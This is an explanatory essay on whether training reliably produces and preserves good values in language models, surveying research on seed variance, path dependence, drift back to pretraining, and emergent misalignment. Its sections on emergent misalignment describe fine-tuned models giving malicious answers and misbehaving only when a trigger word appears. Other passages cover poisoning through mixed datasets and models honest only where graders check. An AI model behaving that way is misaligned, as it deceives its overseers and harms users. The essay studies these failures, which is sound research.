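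A network trained only on short sums could learn a general method for addition or one that works only for short numbers, and it would score the same on short sums either way. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained many networks on addition with different random seeds and tested them on sums longer than those in training. At many network sizes, the results clustered into two groups, one that did well and one that did badly.

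The same thing happens in language models. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) describes earlier work in which models of the same size either solved a task reliably or failed it completely, depending on the random seed. Larger models were more likely to succeed. The paper confirmed in Pythia models that such abilities can appear suddenly and at random during training, when a model learns to attend to the right parts of the text.

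Waddington's picture would predict two groups below a fork, with little in between. An average over such groups is misleading. If 80% of runs learn to be honest in general and 20% learn to be honest only where graders can check, hardly any run produces a model like the average. A developer who trains once gets one kind or the other, and tests on questions that graders can check won't show which.

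### The dispute over path dependence

Path dependence is the degree to which the result of training depends on the route taken as well as on the data and objective. *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, an essay on an online forum, describes what high and low path dependence would each mean for AI alignment, without taking a position on which is true.

| | If path dependence is high | If path dependence is low |
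|---|---|---|
| Testing a model halfway through training | The result probably still holds at the end | Later training may overturn it |
| Stepping in early to shape the model | Can have a lasting effect | Tends to wash out |
| Companies using slightly different methods | May get models with different values | Probably get similar values |

Canalization corresponds roughly to low path dependence. As the table shows, its strongest form would make every training run turn out alike but leave developers few chances to correct a run early in training.

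Similarity between companies' models also changes the kind of risk. Suppose ten companies use similar methods, each with a 20% chance of producing a model with bad values. If the outcomes are independent, there is an 89% chance that at least one model is bad, but only about one chance in ten million that all ten are. If the outcomes are identical, there is a 20% chance that all ten are bad and an 80% chance that none are. Which case is worse depends on whether good systems could contain a bad one before it did irreparable harm.

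Readers of the essay disagreed about which case is real. One was willing to bet that most current networks have almost no path dependence, since results replicate so well. Another gave the example of a small network trained to separate two groups of points. Penalising large weights for only the first 100 steps made the network learn a different boundary, which it kept for at least 5,000 further steps. The first reader accepted that such an intervention could have this effect but wouldn't call it path dependence, because nearly every run reaches the same solution without a deliberate intervention.

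Much of this dispute arises because people have different disturbances in mind. An outcome can be almost certain under random seeds and still be easy to change on purpose. Suppose a run has one chance in 10¹⁵ of reaching a certain solution by luck. Choosing that solution takes about 50 bits of information, and a simple change to the early training can supply them. So even when results vary little between seeds, a determined developer or saboteur may still be able to steer them.

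The later experiments best fit a third position, that path dependence is low for training error but moderate to high for particular behaviours. The Pythia runs had similar accuracy, but their answers agreed with a kappa of only about 0.5. They also give some evidence on testing partway through training. At step 10,000, about 7% of the way through, a model's answers predicted its final ones about as well as a different run's answers did, again with a kappa of about 0.5. The two runs that went wrong had begun to diverge from the others long before their scores fell, but the researchers couldn't reliably predict the poor results until at least step 120,000.

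Another reader expected most of the path dependence that matters for safety to come from models whose behaviour affects their own training data. In reinforcement learning, graders can reward only the answers a model gives, so two runs could drift apart even if their pretraining was almost identical. Because most of the seed experiments concern pretraining or fine-tuning on fixed examples, they probably understate how much chance matters in training current models.

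If path dependence is low, the outcome depends mainly on which solutions training favours. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues use a result from Bayesian statistics to show how it could favour a bad one. With n training examples, each solution has a cost of approximately

n × error + λ × log n

where λ measures how complex the solution is, and solutions with lower costs are more probable. Suppose that a simple but misaligned solution has an error 0.001 higher than the intended one and a λ that is 5 lower. The simple solution then has the lower cost until there are about 55,000 examples. At 10,000 examples it is so much more probable that practically every run would find it. Gradient descent may not follow this formula, since it doesn't choose solutions by their Bayesian probability. But the example shows how training could be almost perfectly canalized and still miss the target by a margin too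 small to notice in the score.

### Which outcomes training canalizes

There is good evidence that training canalizes overall performance against changes of seed, and fairly good evidence that it does the same for the order in which abilities appear and for the prediction of common words. The training objective measures these outcomes or depends heavily on them, so if a run falls behind on one, its error is higher and gradient descent corrects the shortfall.

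In the experiments, networks vary more in outcomes that probably have little effect on the training score. Individual answers, accuracy on sums longer than those in training, and the strength of cognitive biases all vary with the random seed. Broad preferences look steadier, but the models that share them also share much of their training data, and the models' finer trade-offs change with the task.

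These results partly support the transfer argument. Training buffers some disturbances, as assumed in line 4, even without a long history of selection. But most of that buffering protects performance, so it would protect values only to the extent that performance depends on them. None of these results support line 6, the claim that the outcome is the one developers intend.

Researchers could test values more directly with existing models. The ten Pythia runs at the largest size are public, so someone could give all ten the same post-training, repeat it with several seeds, and measure how much of the variation in honesty comes from pretraining and how much from post-training. But models that small may not have dispositions stable enough to be worth measuring, and pretraining a much larger model ten times would be extremely expensive.

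## Whether trained values persist or recover after disturbance

In the 1890s the biologist Hans Driesch shook apart the cells of two-cell sea urchin embryos, and single cells grew into complete, though smaller, larvae. Trained values might be similarly resilient. Even if training runs don't all produce the same values, good values might resist later changes or return after them. This would help developers a lot, because they often train models further after release, and anyone who downloads a model's weights can fine-tune it for other purposes.

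Language models do show both resistance and return. But the disposition that resists or returns is often one that developers were trying to remove.

### Drift back towards pretraining

Post-training uses far less data than pretraining, and Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that this makes its effects easy to undo. They compare a model to two springs joined end to end, where a pull stretches the softer spring further. The size of a dataset corresponds to the stiffness of a spring:

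size of dataset × change in the model's fit to it ≈ the same for each dataset

If pretraining used 1,000 times as much data as post-training, a little further training should disturb what the model learned in post-training about 1,000 times as much as what it learned in pretraining. The exact ratio is doubtful because the derivation assumes that the model learned from all the data together, whereas developers train in stages.

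The experiments are better evidence. To measure resistance, the researchers fine-tuned three Llama models on three kinds of examples and saved each model at three points during training. They then trained earlier versions to imitate later ones, and later versions to imitate earlier ones. Training later versions to imitate earlier ones was easier in all 27 comparisons, as measured by lower training error. The gap was sometimes large (0.167 against 0.235) and sometimes negligible (0.1719 against 0.1721).

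To measure how readily models return to their pretrained behaviour, Ji and colleagues trained two models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers and then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models with more safe training started out safer, but they lost their safety faster and ended up less safe. The decline slowed after the initial drop. They think this was because the models were by then close to their pretrained behaviour and harder to move away from it. The effect was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

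This is a form of robustness, since something from pretraining survives post-training and the model tends to return to it. In Waddington's picture, pretraining carves a deep valley and post-training pushes the ball partway up the side. But the valley floor is whatever best predicts the pretraining text, which contains fraud and cruelty as well as kindness. If pretraining leaves a model's values at 0.7 on the earlier scale and post-training moves them to 1.0, this robustness pulls them back towards 0.7.

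The return experiment used unsafe examples, which would make a model less safe even if nothing were pulling it back. Training on material unrelated to safety is a cleaner test. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, first made models safe with one of four datasets, which ranged from fixed-template answers to answers in many styles. They then fine-tuned the models on ordinary instructions. Safety still declined, and faster in the models that had learned from the narrower datasets.

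They explain this with an equation for how fine-tuning changes the probability S that a model gives a good answer. One part of the change comes from the new data. The other part depends only on the model's current state, and in the simplest case it is proportional to

−S × N₊ + (1 − S) × N₋

Here N₊ measures how narrow the model's good answers are. It is the sum of the squared probabilities of the possible next words, given that the answer will turn out to be good. N₋ is the same for bad answers. Suppose S is 0.9 and N₋ is 0.1. If every good answer begins with the same word, N₊ is 1 and the expression equals −0.89, a strong push towards worse behaviour. If good answers have ten equally likely first words, N₊ is 0.1 and the expression equals −0.08, a much weaker push.

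The push changes direction when S is low. With both N₊ and N₋ at 0.1, it is +0.08 when S is 0.1. A badly behaved model should therefore be unstable too, and Huang and colleagues found that it was. After they had fine-tuned models to misbehave, a few steps of training on harmless data removed most of the misbehaviour. Nothing in the expression refers to pretraining, so some of what looks like a pull towards pretrained behaviour may be a more general tendency for recent changes to be easy to reverse. (The researchers couldn't measure the two parts of the change directly in a large model, and checked only that its behaviour was consistent with the equation.)

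Developers may also be able to change which values a model tends to return to. *Alignment Pretraining* compared models with 6.9 billion weights, pretrained from scratch, on scenarios that required a choice between a good and a bad action. For one model, about 1% of the pretraining data consisted of extra documents about AIs that behave well when the stakes are high. Before post-training, this model chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 45% for a model without the extra documents. After both received the same post-training, the figures were 9% and 34%.

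However, the effects of pretraining don't always last. Another model was pretrained on extra documents about AIs behaving badly, and it chose the bad action 51% of the time before post-training. Afterwards it misbehaved less than the ordinary model. The researchers suggest that seeing more bad behaviour early on may have made that behaviour easier to find and remove during post-training. The order and size of the datasets therefore can't alone determine what persists.

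### How a narrow fault spreads

A small amount of fine-tuning can also change a model's character far more than the content of the training data would suggest. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with code, each answered with code that contained a security flaw and no comment about it. Afterwards the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also sometimes responded to harmless questions unrelated to code with claims that AIs should enslave people, dangerous advice or praise for Nazi ideology.

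The researchers call this emergent misalignment. On eight selected questions, 20% of the model's answers were misaligned, while the original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers. The more capable GPT-4.1 gave them about 50% of the time. These rates depend heavily on the questions. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, notes that Betley's group found a rate of only 6% on a wider set of 48 questions it had fixed in advance.

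Training on secure code did not cause the problem. Neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a security class, so the flaws in the code can't explain the change on their own. Betley and colleagues suggest that the change depends on the intention the assistant seems to have.

The damage was also uneven. Models fine-tuned on insecure code usually still refused openly harmful requests, but they gave harmful advice to people who hadn't asked for it. Separate models trained to comply with harmful requests did comply, but didn't become broadly misaligned. A disturbance can therefore damage one safety behaviour and leave another largely intact, so a developer who tested only refusals might conclude that the insecure-code models were fine.

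The effect was almost absent in weaker models, which suggests that larger models may not be more robust in every respect. Pretraining makes networks much less sensitive to small random changes in their weights, but fine-tuning makes a directed change, and a more capable model may generalize further from it.

Two results count against explaining emergent misalignment as another case of drift back to pretraining, in which the insecure code simply strips away the developers' post-training. Betley and colleagues also found the effect in a pretrained model that had received no post-training, so there was nothing to strip away. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) compared misaligned models with their pretrained versions question by question. If fine-tuning had restored the pretrained behaviour, both should have done badly on the same questions. But on the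 two larger sets of questions, the average correlation between their harmlessness scores was only about 0.3, which would account for about 9% of the variation.

Zhang and colleagues also looked for a way to teach a model risky financial advice without making it broadly misaligned. They tried different schedules for the size of the training steps, hoping one would lead to a narrower solution. No schedule produced a model that was clearly better behaved and had learned the advice equally well. Broad misalignment, the outcome they wanted to avoid, was canalized across these disturbances.

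### Characters as valleys

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a paper by Anthropic researchers, proposes an explanation for why a model that learns one fault picks up so many others. On this account, a model learns in pretraining to imitate a huge range of characters, and post-training then selects and refines one of them, called the Assistant. Each training example is evidence about what the Assistant is like, so training in effect favors the sort of character who would give that answer to that request.

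For example, suppose a model initially assigns a 0.1% probability to the Assistant being malicious and 99.9% to it being helpful. A helpful assistant puts an unrequested flaw into 1% of its programs, and a malicious one into 80%. The probability of malice rises to 7% after one flawed program, 86% after two, and 99.8% after three. If the user asked for the flaw, however, both characters would supply it, so the example is no evidence of malice. This matches the result of Betley's control experiment. Marks and colleagues compare the unrequested and requested flaws to praising a child for bullying and praising a child for playing a bully in a school play.

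Real models don't follow the calculation exactly. It would make malice practically certain after 6,000 flawed programs, yet GPT-4o answered most of the questions acceptably. An incompetent or sarcastic character might also account for the code, and even a malicious one might answer most questions normally. Marks and colleagues think it goes somewhat too far to treat fine-tuning as only updating probabilities. They are also unsure how much of a model's behaviour comes from the Assistant and how much from the network that produces the Assistant, which might have goals of its own.

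The account still fits Waddington's landscape surprisingly well. Each character would be a valley that pretraining has carved, and post-training would steer the ball into the Assistant's valley. The ball would stay there after a small push, but a bigger push, or one in the right direction, would send it over a ridge into another character's valley, and the model would take on that character's other habits too. Similarly, a badly timed heat shock can turn a fruit fly's halteres into wings, which are abnormal there but are organised structures that the fly already had the means to build. The account would also explain why improvements can spread, as when training on stories about admirable AIs made Claude behave better in quite different situations.

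The comparison fails in one important way, because a cell ends up in one valley, whereas the same fine-tuned model can give a malicious answer to one question and a kind answer to the next. Betley and colleagues found more misalignment when they asked for answers formatted as code, like the training examples. They also trained models that misbehaved only when a certain word appeared in the request. So it is more accurate to say that a model has some probability of being in each valley and that the conversation changes those probabilities. Finding a model in the right valley during a test is therefore weak evidence of where a different conversation would put it.

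Nadaf's experiments directly support the idea that the valleys exist before harmful fine-tuning pushes a model into them. Nadaf had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model, read the same answers twice, once with the speaker described as reckless and once as cautious. Since the answers were identical, any difference in the model's internal activity reflected who seemed to be speaking. The difference followed a similar pattern across four unrelated subjects. When Nadaf removed this pattern from the activity throughout harmful fine-tuning, the rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random pattern of the same size made no difference. Adding the pattern to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

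Return can therefore work against developers. Nadaf tried three ways of editing the weights after the harmful fine-tuning, and the disposition survived all of them. In the clearest case, about 97% of the structure that carried it formed again inside the part of the model's activity that the edit had cleared. (These results come from one model, and removing the pattern during fine-tuning also stopped the model from learning the narrow task. The model had already been through post-training, so they don't prove that pretraining created the pattern.)

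Harmful fine-tuning may also damage the landscape itself. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) asked models from four families to play 100 characters and answer a questionnaire about morality with ratings from 0 to 5. GPT-4o chose 0 or 5 in 19% of its answers before fine-tuning and in 73% after training on insecure code, so the characters had become cruder. When the models answered the same question repeatedly in the same role, a measure of their consistency fell by an average of 75% after fine-tuning.

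If the models had only moved from one intact character to another, they should still have been able to play the other characters. But training on secure code also reduced the consistency by 60% and raised GPT-4o's share of extreme answers to 48%, so fine-tuning in general causes much of the damage. The models' scores on a general knowledge test did not clearly fall. In terms of the landscape, fine-tuning seems both to move the ball and to wear down some of the ridges, much as impairing Hsp90 in fruit flies exposes differences that normal development hides.

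### How quickly models recover

Emergent misalignment would be less worrying if a misaligned model returned to good behaviour with very little help. Betley and colleagues cite research in which further training on a fairly small number of harmless examples greatly reduced the misalignment, even when the examples came from a different subject. This is close to a test of whether a model can really return to good behaviour, meaning that ordinary training repairs it without being aimed at the damage.

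Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, examined recovery by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe answers to the same questions, then on the risky advice again. At regular intervals they asked it eight harmless questions, 50 times each. Misaligned answers became much more common in the first phase and dropped sharply within the first 40 examples of the second. They stayed rare in the third phase, as if the safe answers had made the model resistant to the risky advice.

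The researchers then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they rewrote the safe answers to match the risky ones in length and repeated the experiment, the third phase made the model misaligned again. The apparent immunity had depended on a difference in length that has nothing to do with values. Rao and colleagues also say in their summary that the rapid recovery largely disappeared once the lengths matched. But their results still show the model recovering soon after the safe training began, so it is unclear how fast recovery is.

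In this experiment, good examples could restore good behaviour, but that behaviour had no lasting resistance to a second disturbance. Other reports of robustness are open to the same doubt, because researchers often write or generate the good and bad training data separately, and the two sets can easily differ in length, tone or layout. A model's reaction to those differences could be mistaken for firm or fragile values.

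A model that seems to have recovered may also keep a trace of the disturbance. Huang and colleagues trained models towards some behaviour, trained them back to roughly where they had started, and then trained them towards the behaviour again. They chose the starting points of the last stage so that all the models scored about the same. Models trained for longer in the first stage still relearned the behaviour faster in the last. This happened with safety, broad misalignment, and a harmless trait, the tendency to write positive or negative film reviews.

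The trace left by earlier training could help or harm. A well-trained model that somebody has corrupted would be easier to restore than one that never had good training. But a model that developers have repaired could become misaligned again after only a few steps of harmful fine-tuning, even if it passes the same tests as a model with a clean history. Similarly, the preference for owls persisted out of sight through ten generations of copying. Training seems to leave a change in a network that remains even after the network's behavior has changed, unlike in Waddington's landscape, where the genes fix the surface and a ball leaves no mark as it rolls.

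### How training history affects stability

*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* tested how training history affects a model's political opinions. The researchers took survey questions on which the majorities of two groups, such as Republicans and Democrats, gave different answers. They trained three open models on eleven sets of examples, in which the share of answers from one group rose from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%.

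They also compared five training sequences, all of which began with imitation of the example answers. One stopped there, and the other four continued with direct preference optimization, with a form of reinforcement learning that compares several of the model's own answers, or with both in either order.

Every sequence exaggerated the majority in its data, at least on questions that the training had covered. If 70% of the examples gave the Democratic answer, the model would typically side with Democrats more than 70% of the time. An even balance is hard to maintain because training magnifies any small imbalance. A developer who wants a model to stay in the middle therefore faces much the same difficulty as with the genes that had to stay at an intermediate level, although those were hard to buffer for a different reason.

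Changing the random seed made little difference, and the exaggeration persisted. The order of the training stages mattered more. Exaggeration was weakest when reinforcement learning came last, and swapping the last two stages changed the result even though the methods were the same. A developer who had used many seeds but only one order would have seen steady results and might have overlooked how much they depended on that order.

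The training method also determined how easily an existing preference could be corrected. The starting models were versions of Llama-3.1-8B that ranged from complete agreement with Republicans to almost complete agreement with Democrats. A second round of imitation with roughly balanced examples brought every version back to the middle. With direct preference optimization, balanced examples left the models close to where they had started, and the most partisan versions needed a clear majority of opposing answers to reach the middle. In some training sequences that included reinforcement learning, no mixture of examples brought certain versions back to the middle. A developer could use a method that makes preferences hard to correct to preserve good values, but it would preserve mistaken ones just as well.

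Models that ended up with similar preferences also differed in how easily those preferences could be changed. The researchers tried several ways of pushing each model towards the party it agreed with less. The table shows the results of two of these methods for versions of Llama-3.1-8B with two stages of training. Each percentage is the share of the model's answers favouring its own side that switched to the other side.

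| Preference after first stage | Preference after last stage | Switched when the prompt ordered it to | Switched after further fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Neutral | 58% | 27% |
| Republican | Neutral | 7% | 28% |
| Democratic | Neutral | 5% | 39% |
| Republican | Republican | 2% | 20% |
| Democratic | Democratic | 14% | 26% |
| Republican | Democratic | 2% | 37% |
| Democratic | Republican | 6% | 35% |

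The models in the first three rows all look neutral, but the prompt swayed those that had always been neutral far more often than those that once had a clear preference. Having had a clear preference seems to make a model's answers harder to sway, even after later training has removed the preference.

Further fine-tuning produced a different pattern. Models whose preference had reversed were easier to change than models that had kept the same one, and the gap was much larger with three stages of training (62% to 83%, compared with 25% to 28%). Changing a reversed model meant returning it to its first preference, so this may be the same faster relearning that Huang and colleagues observed. The table covers only one model and one pair of groups, and opinions on survey questions are simpler than a disposition such as honesty. Even so, the results are a clear reason not to judge how durable a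 model's values are from its present answers.

Preferences can also persist in other models. When the researchers trained smaller models on the partisan models' answers to maths problems and general knowledge questions, the smaller models acquired some of the political preference. This resembles subliminal learning, but it also happened between different model families, where subliminal learning usually fails.

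The effect of harmful training data depends on the clean data mixed with it. Clean examples can dilute harmful ones, as in an experiment cited by Betley and colleagues, where insecure code had to make up at least 75% of the mixture to cause emergent misalignment. But *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that clean data can also strengthen the effect of bad data. In its experiments, bad examples did little by themselves, but when the researchers added similar clean examples, the model learned to misbehave in a particular circumstance while behaving normally in most conversations. The contrast between the two kinds of example apparently helped the model connect the bad behaviour with that circumstance.

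These results make it hard to predict how much a dataset will disturb a model's values. The same bad examples can be harmless in one mixture and damaging in another, so a claim that a model's values can withstand a certain amount of bad data needs to specify what the rest of the data contains. A developer who screened each dataset separately could approve both and still produce the fault by combining them.
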